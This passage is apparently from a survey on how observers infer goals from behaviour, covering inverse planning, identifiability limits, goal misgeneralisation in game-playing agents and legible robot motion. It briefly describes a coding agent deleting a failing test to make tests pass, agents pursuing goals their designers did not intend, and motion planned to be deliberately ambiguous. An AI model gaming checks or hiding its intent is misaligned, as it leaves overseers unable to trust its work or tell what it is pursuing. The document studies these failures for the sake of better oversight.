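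The three maze models are tractable, but Blokpoel and colleagues consider them too narrow because people often want several things at once. In their example, a boy whose stomach is rumbling goes to the kitchen, rejects a sour apple and eats a candy bar. His mother concludes that he was hungry and wanted something sweet. Finding the most probable combination of goals is intractable in general, which means no method solves every case quickly unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is wrong.

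Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues (2013), in *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference*, looked for restrictions that would make the problem tractable. They found that it is tractable if there are few possibilities for each goal and either the agent pursues few goals at once or one explanation is much more probable than the others. With three goals and ten possibilities for each, for example, there are only 1,000 combinations to check. Without a limit on the possibilities for each goal, the problem stays hard even if the observer sees only a few actions, the agent has few actions to choose from and it pursues few goals at once.

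Both solutions need a short list of possibilities for each goal, so the theory's claim to explain fast judgments depends on the hypothesis set. An experiment that gives people three goals to choose from removes the main difficulty, so a good fit there can't show that the same calculation would be fast enough in a kitchen.

The intractability results are about the problem itself and apply to any procedure that solves it, so they hold even if inverse planning describes only what people compute and not how they do it, as its supporters often say. Blokpoel and colleagues point out that finding an approximately best explanation can be intractable too, so it isn't enough to say that people approximate. If people use a particular approximation that is fast, they argue, that approximation is the real theory and needs testing in its own right. The block-stacking model is a good example of what they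 are asking for.

But a problem that is intractable in general can still be easy in most of the cases people meet. The philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki has proposed that culture helps through *mindshaping*, in which teaching, imitation and social norms make people more alike and easier to read. Zeppi and Blokpoel find that mindshaping could plausibly make behaviour less ambiguous or limit how many goals people pursue at once, but they know of no cultural process that would shorten the list of possible goals. Even if everyone shares the same goals, there may be a great many of them. Observers therefore need another way to pick out the few worth considering, such as noticing which goals the agent's latest actions suggest.

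### When the true goal is missing

Every method that picks out a few goals will sometimes leave out the right one. For instance, ROTE's language model described an agent's patrol of a grid as "essentially random exploration".

Bayes' rule divides the probability among the goals on the list so that the total is always 1. If all of them are wrong, the one that best fits the actions can still get a probability close to 1, so a high probability doesn't show that the list includes the true goal. Investigators who draw up a list of possible motives for an AI agent face the same risk.

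Suppose the agent on the open grid is going to C, at (0,6), six squares due north of the start, but the observer's list of candidate goals contains only A and B. After the agent takes three steps north, the observer gives A a probability of 0.996. If C had been on the list with the same prior as the others, C would have a probability of 0.81 and A would have 0.19.

More evidence makes the inference worse. The agent takes three more steps north and ends up well past A. These steps are very unlikely if the goal is A, but even less likely if it is B, so the probability of A rises to 0.998.

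The observer can catch the error by checking how likely the steps are under each goal, as well as which goal makes them more likely. An agent going to A would take those last three steps about once in 3,000 times, while one moving at random would take them once in 64. So the observer could add "something else" to its list of goals and model that option as random movement. If the option has a prior of 10% and A and B share the rest equally, its probability is 4% after three steps north and 65% after six.

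This safeguard works slowly, because the agent's path at first makes sense for A. It also can't distinguish an unlisted goal from a very unreliable agent, or identify the missing goal. To do that, the observer has to think of new candidates and decide when to look for them. ROTE replaces a program only if it predicts none of 20 actions correctly. The block-stacking model proposes new words after every step, whereas people keep their early guesses for longer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that people may decide when to look for new ones as they go along.

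## What can behaviour not reveal about an agent's goal?

An observer who has considered every possible goal and watches an agent indefinitely may still be unable to tell which goal it has. *Identifiability* is the question of whether unlimited data about an agent's behaviour would single out one goal. In many situations, several goals would fit the data equally well.

### Different goals, same actions

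In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out which reward functions would make a given policy optimal. They described the basic difficulty that there are usually a great many. A reward of zero for everything is always among them, because every policy then does equally well. To choose among the rest, Ng and Russell looked for a reward function under which the agent's policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible, which is a reasonable preference but not one that the behaviour requires.

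An observer can learn more from softmax choice, because an agent that rarely takes an action probably considers it much worse than the others. But some reward functions produce exactly the same softmax policy, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that no amount of data can distinguish them. For example, suppose an agent on its way to B in the earlier grid gains 5 points whenever it steps onto a certain square and loses 5 whenever it steps off. It has to leave the square to reach B, so the gains and losses always cancel. This agent would take every action exactly as often as one that only wanted to reach B.

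The two agents would behave differently if they cared less about later rewards than about immediate ones. The first agent might then go out of its way to visit the square, because the 5 points gained now would outweigh the 5 points lost later. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that an observer can largely resolve the ambiguity for such agents by seeing them act with two different degrees of patience, or in environments that differ enough. Observers can rarely choose how patient an agent is, so changing the environment is usually more practical.

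The ambiguity is often harmless. It doesn't matter which goal is right if every goal that fits the behaviour would lead to the same actions in the situations an observer cares about.

Even goals that eventually require different actions can share their first steps. Suppose an agent wants one of five gems. Four are in a locked room, and the only key is due north of the agent. The fifth lies in the open, due east. The agent takes three steps north. With equal priors and β = 1, the probability that it wants the gem in the open falls from 20% to about 0.02%. The probability for each of the other four rises to 25% and stays there until the agent has fetched the key, opened the door and turned towards one of them.

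An observer may learn that an agent needs a key without learning what for. Money, tools and information have even more uses than a key, so an observer can't infer much about the final goal of an agent that starts by collecting them.

### Is the agent competent, or does it want something else?

These examples assume that the agent is at least trying to get what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could infer without that assumption. They describe an agent as a reward function paired with a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy and includes all of the agent's biases and mistakes. The observer knows the policy perfectly and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

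This turns out to be impossible, because any reward function fits any policy if the observer chooses the planner to match. Suppose someone wins most of their chess games. They may want to win and be good at chess, but the following explanations fit their moves just as well:

- They want nothing at all, and would make these moves whatever they wanted.
- They want to make exactly these moves, each for its own sake.
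- They want to avoid exactly these moves, and always do what they least want to do.
- They want to lose, but they have everything backwards and pick the moves that a good player would pick to win.

Softmax choice allows the same kind of reversal. The formula depends on β multiplied by Q, so changing the sign of both leaves every probability unchanged. Inverse planning avoids the perverse interpretation only by assuming β is positive.

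Watching the agent in more environments doesn't help identify its goal, because a player who wants to lose but always picks the worst moves for losing will play exactly like a good player who wants to win, in every tournament. Whatever someone does to help the agent, there is a reward function that fits its behaviour and makes the result at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

Choosing the simplest explanation would not reliably pick out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Any pair that fits the behaviour is enough to reproduce the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy. The first three explanations on the list add only a line or two of code to the policy, so they are about as simple as possible. The last is the sensible explanation with two minus signs added, so it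 is about as simple as the sensible one.

The sensible explanation is probably longer than the first three because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how bad they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A full explanation would have to give the size of this effect for each person and say why it was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann present this part of the argument as a conjecture. Their results also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible explanation is a single character.

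Opposite goals can also fit the same action when the agent isn't perverse. In another of their examples, Alice has a full house in a poker game against Bob, and only one unlikely pair of cards could beat it. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he holds those cards. We could probably find out by watching her play when she knows Bob's hand, though this would again assume that she acts sensibly on what she knows. If Alice were a computer program, we could also check whether it calculates the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour.

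In practice, people often agree about one another's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what agents tend to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour, and that these assumptions don't come from observation alone. The infant studies fit this well, since six-month-olds expected an efficient jump even from an agent that had been wasteful before. But the agreement is limited, as Armstrong and Mindermann also cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

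Their proof is therefore a weak objection to inverse planning as a theory of human judgment, because the theory is largely a proposal about what those shared assumptions are. It is a stronger objection to the hope that an observer could confirm the assumptions just by collecting more behaviour.

Another reply is that the choice between these explanations doesn't matter for prediction. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post that discusses the paper, compares the explanations to scientific theories that make identical predictions, so either can be used. Someone who only wants to predict the chess player's next move can ignore the possibility that the player wants to lose, but a friend who is thinking of helping the player win needs to consider it.

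### What a wrong assumption costs

Observers have to assume something about how an agent plans, so it matters what happens when they are wrong. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested this with simulated people, because nobody can be certain what a real person wants. They gave the simulated people various biases, such as being short-sighted, too optimistic or too confident that they could control chance events. An observer then tried to infer each one's reward function from a short sequence of actions.

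When the observer treated a biased person as rational apart from random slips (softmax choice), it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. In one example, a short-sighted person goes to a nearby reward because a better one is too far away for them to consider. An observer that assumes softmax choice concludes that the distant reward can't be much better. The behaviour is no evidence for this, because the person would have gone to the nearby reward however good the distant one was.

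The observer's model didn't have to be exact. Knowing the type of bias was often enough, even without knowing how strong it was. Mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another still worked better than assuming the agent made random mistakes.

Chan and colleagues also found that biased behaviour can be more informative than rational behaviour, if the observer understands the bias. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned well merged between two other cars whether or not the driver wanted to go fast. A driver who didn't plan far ahead and cared a lot about speed tried to overtake by going off the road, so an observer could tell the two preferences apart. The simulation had four possible reward functions. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, the observer typically gave the true reward function a probability of about 25%, no better than a guess. When the driver planned three steps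 ahead, this rose to about 50%.

These observers often had a badly wrong model, but in the worst case even a slightly wrong model can be disastrous. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that when an agent chooses from a continuous range of actions, a model that is almost exactly right in every situation can still lead to an inferred reward function very far from the true one.

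Suppose people can set a dial anywhere from 0 to 1, and those who want a low value usually choose low settings. One person wants a low value and usually chooses this way, but has a strange attachment to a tiny range of settings around 0.9. Each setting in that range is more probable than any setting outside it, but the range is so narrow that the person chooses from it only once in a thousand times. A model that leaves out this quirk is almost perfect, but an observer who uses it and sees only a setting of 0.9 will wrongly conclude that the person wants a high value.

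Real people are unlikely to have quirks that coincide so neatly with what an observer sees. Hong and colleagues therefore looked for conditions that would rule such cases out, and found one called *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, it means that as a reward steadily increases, an action that has started to become less likely can't become more likely again. For instance, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them switch to vanilla. Under this condition,

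average squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the model of the agent

where c measures how strongly the condition holds. The error in the model is the average difference between its predicted action probabilities and the true ones, over the situations the agent visits. If the observer halves this error, the limit on the reward error also halves.

The condition doesn't always hold, and Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that violates it. They also assume that perfect knowledge of how the agent plans would be enough to identify the reward, which sets aside the ambiguities described above. Their experiments are still encouraging. Ten people played a game in which they tried to land a spacecraft on a pad, and many crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. An observer had to infer the pad's location from the way they flew. As its model of the players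 became more accurate, its estimate steadily improved.

These results are all about machines that infer what people want, but the same mathematics applies when a person infers what a machine wants. A person who misunderstands how an AI agent makes mistakes can also end up further from the truth about its goal than if they had never watched it. For example, someone asks a coding agent to make all the tests pass, and it deletes the one that fails. If they assume it understood the request as a colleague would, they may conclude that it wanted to hide a bug, when it may just have taken the request literally.

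The reassuring part of the results applies less well to AI systems. It applies to observers whose model of the agent is already nearly right, and people have much less reason to expect their model of an unfamiliar AI system to be nearly right than their model of another person. However, evaluators can put an AI system through the same situation many times with small changes, which is rarely possible with people.

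### What will the agent do somewhere new?

A goal that fits everything an agent has done so far may still give the wrong prediction in a new situation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with AI agents that learned to play the video game CoinRun. The player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end.

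The agents became good at the game, but their success fitted both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of going right. Both goals lead to the same actions in every training level, so an observer couldn't tell which one the agents had, however many levels they watched. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend.

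Even with the coin moved, an agent that ran to the end could have been going right or heading for the wall there. A further test separated these possibilities by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. But a separate part of the system, which estimates how good each position is, rated positions just before the wall highest. So it isn't clear that the system as a whole had a single goal for an observer to find.

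Success rates can also be misleading. In a later experiment, reported in *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the usual training got the moved coin in 59% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The 59% is weak evidence of an interest in coins, because the coin is often on the way and the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found similar ambiguities in other games:

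- **Colour or shape.** An agent learned to go to a yellow diagonal line. When it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it usually went for the gem (89% of the time).
- **Keys or chests.** Another agent received rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it even tried to collect the pictures of keys in its own inventory display.

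In the second case, collecting keys had become closer to a goal in its own right, though an observer would naturally have seen it as a step towards opening chests.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made agents much more likely to go for it in new levels. In a replication described in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level was enough to make agents go for coins elsewhere too. The agents were small neural networks, each trained on a single game, so the results show that such failures happen but not how common they are in current AI systems.

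*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives what an observer can be certain of in a new setting. Its assumptions favour the observer. The agent has an internal model of the world and chooses whatever it expects to produce the best result. In the original setting the agent is *grounded*, meaning that it is right about the effects of every action. The observer knows what counts as a good result for the agent and has data on how each action turned out. The observer is uncertain only about the agent's beliefs about the new setting.

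In the main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. There are five equally common types of patient, but nobody can see which type a patient is. Two of the types have blood pressure in a certain range, and the other three don't. Treatment 1 works for three of the five types and treatment 0 for two, so the AI learns to prefer treatment 1. A hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that puts everyone's blood pressure in that range. Which treatment will it choose?

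The data show that treatment 1 works for both of the types that were already in the range, while treatment 0 works for only one. But nobody has seen the other three types with that blood pressure. The AI may believe that treatment 1 would work for two of those three and treatment 0 for none, or that treatment 0 would work for all three and treatment 1 for none. Both beliefs fit all the data, but they lead to opposite choices.

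| Share of patients who recover | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original setting, both internal models | 40% | 60% |
| New setting, first internal model | 20% | 80% |
| New setting, second internal model | 80% | 40% |

The first theorem in the paper gives the exact condition for ruling out an action. The observer compares the worst case for one treatment with the best case for the other. In this example, they can rule out treatment 0 if

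P(in range and treatment 1 works) > P(in range and treatment 0 works) + P(not in range)

where all the probabilities come from the original setting. The left side assumes that treatment 1 would fail for everyone whose response is unknown, and the right side assumes that treatment 0 would work for all of them. Here the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the observer can't rule out treatment 0. They can't rule out treatment 1 either, because its best case is 1.0 and the worst case for treatment 0 is 0.2.

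Whether an observer can predict the AI's choice in a new situation depends heavily on how common that situation was in the original data. Suppose that, for patients in the range, treatment 1 still always works and treatment 0 works half the time. If more than two-thirds of the original patients had been in the range, the observer could rule out treatment 0 and, with only two treatments, would know that the AI would choose treatment 1. If the condition fails for every pair of actions, there are always internal models that fit the data but imply different best choices. A cleverer analysis of the same data can't resolve this, but data from additional settings can help.

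Bellot and colleagues also prove that an observer who knows only that something about patients' blood pressure will change, but not how, can't rule out any action, however much data they have from the original setting. The CoinRun agents were in a similar position, because the coin was always at the end in their original training.

These limits rule out certainty, but an observer may still be able to make a good guess. Both internal models in the medical example are rather odd. In the first, the change in blood pressure stops treatment 1 from working for the one type in the unfamiliar group that it used to help, and makes it work for the other two. An observer who considers such reversals unlikely would probably predict treatment 1. But this prediction relies on an assumption about the AI's beliefs, just as our usual interpretation of the chess player relies on one about competence.

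Even in the original setting, behaviour cannot reveal some of an AI's beliefs. Bellot and colleagues count an AI as intending to be fair if it believes that a person's outcome would have been the same had they belonged to a different group. Any behaviour by the AI is compatible with both that belief and the belief that the group makes a large difference.

Predictions become even less certain if the observer doesn't know exactly what the agent wants. In the medical example, the observer can infer that treatment 1 is at most 40 percentage points worse than treatment 0 in the new setting. Suppose the AI is pursuing its own notion of health, which agrees with the official measure at least 90% of the time when that measure shows a good result. Treatment 1 could then be up to 64 points worse by the AI's standards. If the observer doesn't know how the AI's notion relates to the official measure,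 the data place no limit on the difference between the treatments.

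## How can a robot move so that people recognise its goal early?

If people infer an agent's goal by working out which goal would make its movements sensible, a robot can choose movements that make its goal easy to infer. This is useful when people and robots work side by side. For example, someone clearing a table with a robot needs to know which cup the robot is reaching for before it gets there, so they can pick up a different one.

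Sometimes the clearest route is no longer than the others. On the open grid from earlier, an agent going to A must take three steps north and three east, in any order. If it goes north first, the observer gives A a probability of 0.82 after one step. If it goes east first, which is also the way to B, that probability is only 0.38. Both routes take six steps, so a robot sharing the grid with people should go north first.

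An agent going to B has only one shortest route, and the probability of B rises slowly along it, to 0.62, then 0.72, then 0.81. No detour on this grid would do better, but a robot arm isn't confined to squares and can often make its goal clearer by leaving the shortest path.

### Predictable motion and legible motion

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, argued that legible and predictable motion are different and can conflict. *Legible motion* lets an observer who doesn't know the robot's goal identify it quickly and confidently. *Predictable motion* matches what an observer who already knows the goal expects. Roboticists had tended to assume that a robot that moves as people expect will also make its intentions clear.

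Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare moving in a way that makes the goal clear early to writing legibly. People use their usual scrawl in a diary but write more carefully when others have to read the text.

Their mathematics assumes that the observer expects the robot to keep some cost C low, such as the length of its path. A path ξ is more predictable if it costs less:

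predictability(ξ) = exp(−C[ξ])

For legibility, the robot has to estimate what an observer would conclude from the part of the path they have seen. If the robot started at S and has reached Q, the probability of a goal G is

P(G | path from S to Q) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C[path from S to Q] − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

where V_G(Q) is the lowest possible cost of getting from Q to G, and V_G(S) is the same for the starting point. The formula adds the cost so far to the cheapest way of finishing, then subtracts the cost of the cheapest complete route. The result is the effort the robot would have wasted if G were its goal, which counts against G as before.

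This calculation is nearly the same as the earlier one for the grid, but it leaves out the number of good routes to each goal. After a step north, it gives A a probability of 0.88. After a step east, it gives A 0.50, because that step wastes no effort for either goal.

The legibility score is the average probability of the true goal, G*, over the whole movement, with more weight on the early part:

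legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | path up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) can be T − t, the time left until the movement ends at T. On a grid, the integrals become sums over the steps. For two routes, the table shows the probability of A after each of the first five steps, calculated with the original softmax, and the resulting score. The sixth step has a weight of zero, so it does not affect the score.

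| Route to A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three north, three east | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.93 |
| Two east, three north, one east | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.52 |

The routes cost the same, so they are equally predictable, but one is much more legible.

### When clarity costs extra

Predictability and legibility conflict when the most efficient path looks much the same for several goals. Suppose two cups stand 20 cm apart, and a robot's hand starts 100 cm back from them, on the centre line between them. Each centimetre of movement carries a penalty of 0.3. If the hand goes straight to the right-hand cup, the formula gives that cup a probability of only 0.64 at the halfway point. If the hand swings out to the right, so that it is 25 cm from the centre line halfway along, the probability is 0.93, but the path is about 8% longer.

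Dragan and Srinivasa's program finds such movements by starting with the most efficient path and repeatedly adjusting it to raise the legibility score. The result looks like exaggeration, a standard technique in animation, although nobody programmed the robot to exaggerate. The robot has to exaggerate more when the objects are closer together. If it is reaching for the middle of three objects in a row, the straight path is already the most legible, because a swing to either side would suggest one of the others.

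Exaggerated movement can have drawbacks besides a longer path. In one example, the program moves much closer to an obstacle than people would expect, because that best shows which goal it is heading for.

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to test whether they would respond as the theory predicts. They made videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a person, each reaching for one of two nearby objects. In one version the reach was direct, and in the other it swung out to the side.

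Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. Wrong answers scored zero, and correct answers scored more the earlier they came. The average score was 6.75 for the exaggerated reach and 5.73 for the direct one, while random guessing would have scored about 2.5. Other participants, who knew the goal in advance, drew the path they expected and rated how well the video matched it. On average, they rated the direct reach 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale.

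Both results support the theory, but the choice of path explained only about 2% of the variation in each measure. HERB's direct reach was no more predictable than its exaggerated one. Exaggeration helped least when the character was a person. Viewers were usually right but waited longer to answer, perhaps because they have firm expectations about how people move and lose confidence when someone moves oddly.

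### How far to exaggerate

The legibility score keeps rising as the robot exaggerates its movement. If the hand in the cup example swung out a metre to the right, the formula would give the right-hand cup a probability of 0.995 at the halfway point. But the path would be more than twice as long as the direct one, and most people would probably think the robot was broken or had another goal. The formula can't represent that reaction because it divides all the probability between the two cups.

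Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, therefore put a limit on the cost of the path:

C[ξ] ≤ limit

They call the paths within this limit a *trust region* because the model of the observer is trustworthy only there. The formula can't determine the limit, so researchers have to find it through tests with people.

In one such test, 297 people each watched a dot follow one of seven paths, ranging from the direct path to one with a limit of 320. As before, they stopped the video when they thought they knew the goal. Scores rose until the limit reached 40, then levelled off. They didn't fall significantly for the most extreme paths, though the researchers had expected them to.

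Many people had stopped the video almost immediately, when the dot set off sharply to one side, so their answers gave no information about the middle of the path. In a follow-up, 90 people watched the whole first half before answering. They were right more often, and more confident, with a limit of 40 than with either the direct path or a limit of 320. With a limit of 320, they were also more likely to think the dot was heading for neither object. A moderate swing worked best in this test, which used only a dot and two possible goals.

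### Does it help people work with the robot?

*Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) tested whether predictable and legible motion help people work with a robot on a shared physical task. The results suggested that both kinds of motion improve performance and make the collaboration more fluent, with gains in measures such as trust and comfort.

Later studies have had more mixed results. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to supervise a robot arm that put coloured shapes into holes of the same colour. If they thought the arm was about to make a mistake, they could take hold of it and guide it to the right place. Each person supervised 64 attempts. The arm moved predictably, legibly or in a deliberately misleading way, and its plans were correct either 75% or 25% of the time.

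The researchers expected legible motion to help people correct mistakes earlier and judge better when to step in. They found no evidence of either. The robot's competence had a larger effect, but not the one they had expected. People failed to correct 11% of the incompetent robot's mistakes but only 3% of the competent robot's. They also interfered unnecessarily with 10% of the competent robot's successful plans, compared with 2% of the incompetent robot's. The researchers suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and step in as soon as something seems wrong.

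Legibility did affect the corrections themselves. People who put more physical effort into a correction generally placed the shape more precisely, but this link was weaker when an incompetent robot moved legibly than when it moved predictably. With only ten people in each combination of competence and motion, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit of legibility. Legibility may also have helped less because half of the planned failures missed the holes altogether, and legible motion is designed to help people choose between goals they already have in mind.

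Legible motion had a much larger effect in a study where the robot had no goal of its own. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is about robot arms for people with motor impairments. The user steers with a joystick while the robot infers which object they want and helps them reach it. If two objects lie in nearly the same direction, the user can't tell which one the robot is helping with, so they have to keep steering.

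Their robot moves in a way that reveals its guess. Planning a whole legible path in advance isn't practical when the user may change direction at any moment, so the robot scores each possible action separately:

legibility of an action = log P(action | inferred goal) − log P(action | most likely rival)

If the inferred goal on the grid is A, a step north scores 1.5 and a step east scores −0.5. The robot then chooses the action that best combines legibility with progress towards the goal.

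Twenty people tried this in a simulation with two close targets. Halfway through each attempt, the program paused and asked which target the robot had inferred. With ordinary assistance, people were right 54% of the time, which is about chance. They were right 96% of the time with a moderate weight on legibility and 99% with a high weight. In a second study, 15 people used a real arm to reach one of two boxes 8 cm apart. Legible motion reduced their joystick effort by 27% but increased the time per attempt by 12%, from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds.

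In the simulation, some people found the robot too assertive at the highest legibility setting. Liu and colleagues didn't test what happens when the robot is confident but wrong. Legible motion would reveal the mistake sooner, but in their system a confident robot also takes more control, so the user might have to struggle to correct it.

### Which intention should the robot show?

Most of these studies assume that people want to know where a robot will end up. In a corridor, a pedestrian usually cares more about which side it will pass on. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) tested this in a hallway two metres wide. Forty-five people walked back and forth to put stickers on boards at each end, and on every trip they met a wheeled robot coming the other way.

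Each person met the robot under five control programs. The table shows how long before their closest approach the person and the robot were on course to pass at a comfortable distance, and people's ratings of the robot's competence on a nine-point scale.

| What the robot signalled | Seconds before passing | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| The passing side that was already emerging | 1.63 | 5.75 |
| The side that the person seemed less likely to take | 1.16 | 5.66 |
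| A side chosen at random | 1.22 | 5.05 |
| Nothing | 0.28 | 5.05 |
| Its destination | 0.08 | 4.62 |

A robot that signalled its destination did no better than one that signalled nothing. This makes sense, because a robot going down a corridor is obviously heading for the other end. Its most efficient path is already the most legible one, and it runs straight towards the pedestrian.

The programs that adapted to the person did best, but they also gave way more often, so people may partly have been responding to politeness. The random program helps separate the effect of signalling from that of politeness. It often passed on the unconventional side and ignored what the person wanted, yet encounters still resolved about a second earlier than when the robot signalled nothing.

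People's ratings of how quickly and accurately they could tell where the robot was heading did not differ significantly between the programs. The researchers calculated the times in the table only afterwards, as an exploratory analysis. People also walked more smoothly when the robot signalled a side, a comparison the researchers had planned in advance.

Robots can also show their intentions in ways other than motion. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) showed 210 people short videos of a four-legged robot and asked what it would do next. Participants had six possible answers, so random guesses would be right about 17% of the time.

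| Signal | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Body movement, such as leaning | 44% |
| Lights | 58% |
| Spoken message | 82% |
| Written message | 88% |

People predicted better with body movement than with no signal, but they felt slightly less confident. The researchers hadn't optimised the movements for legibility, so better ones might narrow the gap with text. Text probably also has an advantage in an online video, where there is no street noise and the words are always in view. Even so, if a robot can display "turning left", an exaggerated turn may not add much. Combining several signals didn't make people more accurate than a single clear message.

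### From movements to plans

A robot can also reveal its goal through the order of its actions. For example, a person who is baking a cake is easier to recognise as doing so if they take out the flour before the eggs, because eggs could also be for an omelette. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) describes how to use ordinary planning software to find plans that make the goal easier to recognise.

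The method uses a planner to generate up to 200 different plans that reach the goal. It models an observer who watches each plan and uses plan recognition, as described earlier, to estimate the probability of each of four candidate goals. A plan scores well if the observer's probabilities are close to the truth throughout. The method subtracts a penalty for each plan's cost from its score and chooses the plan with the best result.

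The researchers tried this on nine kinds of planning problem. For five of them, the table compares the chosen plans with the most efficient ones, where a value of 1.00 means no change.

| Problem | Legibility, no penalty | Cost, no penalty | Legibility, small penalty | Cost, small penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus | 1.32 | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.10 |
| Logistics | 3.08 | 3.21 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
| Block stacking | 2.44 | 6.24 | 1.24 | 2.54 |
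| Grid | 1.03 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| Intrusion detection | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In some problems the robot can make its goal much clearer with little extra work, but in others it gains nothing. In block stacking, the plans became over six times as long, partly because repeating certain actions in a loop kept raising the score. A person would probably find such a plan baffling, like the hand that swings out a metre. With a stronger penalty, the gains almost disappeared in every problem. The study had no human participants, so it's unclear whether a legibility of 3.08 would help anyone recognise a goal sooner.

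### What the robot has to assume about the observer

All of these methods need a model of the person who is watching, and this model can be wrong in several ways.

The observer may have a different idea of what is efficient. When HERB's direct reach was no more predictable, Dragan and Srinivasa asked five other people how they expected the robot to move. Each described a different path. One thought its hand was too big and would knock over the other object, one expected it to move one joint at a time, and another thought it would push against the other object for support. No single cost function could match all these expectations. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that robots could learn what each observer expects, or that people could get used to how a robot moves. In their early results, though, familiarity helped only to a limited extent.

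People may also lack information that the robot has. In an example from Persiani and Hellström, a rescue robot explores a building while a commander follows it on a map that doesn't show the obstacles inside. The commander might mistake a detour around rubble for a trip to another room. The robot therefore has to use the commander's map to judge how clearly its route shows its goal, and its own map to judge how efficient the route is.

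The observer may be considering a different list of goals. Most early studies used two or three objects on an otherwise empty table. In *Through the Clutter* (Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues, 2024), 40 people watched real robot arms reach for one of five objects in a row or one of 20 scattered objects. A new legible planner did about as well as an established one with five objects and significantly better with 20. The new planner steers the hand away from the other objects and keeps it lower than the established planner, which holds the hand high until it is above the target. Results from a tidy table may therefore be a poor guide to which method will work on a crowded workbench.

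The observer's viewpoint also matters. If the robot's hand swings to the right on its way to a cup, someone sitting at the side of the table may see it coming towards them and not notice that it has moved away from the other cup. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) covers planning for several observers at once, including some who can see only part of the scene. The same mathematics could also be used to delay recognition. In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) generated simulated movements that range from very clear to deliberately ambiguous.

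Finally, people may not be paying attention. Goyal and colleagues represent this with a parameter λ, which divides the costs in the observer's calculation. A large λ therefore weakens the evidence in the same way as a small β. In the cup example, λ was effectively 1, and swinging to the right gave the right-hand cup a probability of 0.93 at the halfway point. With λ = 3, the same swing would give it a probability of only 0.71, and the direct reach 0.55. A robot would have to exaggerate more to give a distracted person the same confidence.

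The researchers repeated the hallway study with 45 new people, who listened to a recording through earbuds and answered questions about it on a phone as they walked. They compared the two adaptive programs with the one that signalled nothing. People no longer rated the programs differently, but they still moved differently. With the adaptive programs, they were on course for a comfortable pass 2.35 or 1.78 seconds before the closest point, compared with 0.81 seconds when the robot signalled nothing. The researchers found no evidence for their prediction that legible motion would help distracted people more than attentive ones.

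## How well do people read the goals of AI agents?

Most AI agents aren't designed to be readable, so people interpret them with the assumptions they use for one another. People form those assumptions over a lifetime among other people, who get hungry and bored, avoid danger, know roughly the same everyday facts and make familiar mistakes. An AI agent's behaviour comes from training, and the agent may differ from a person in all of these ways.

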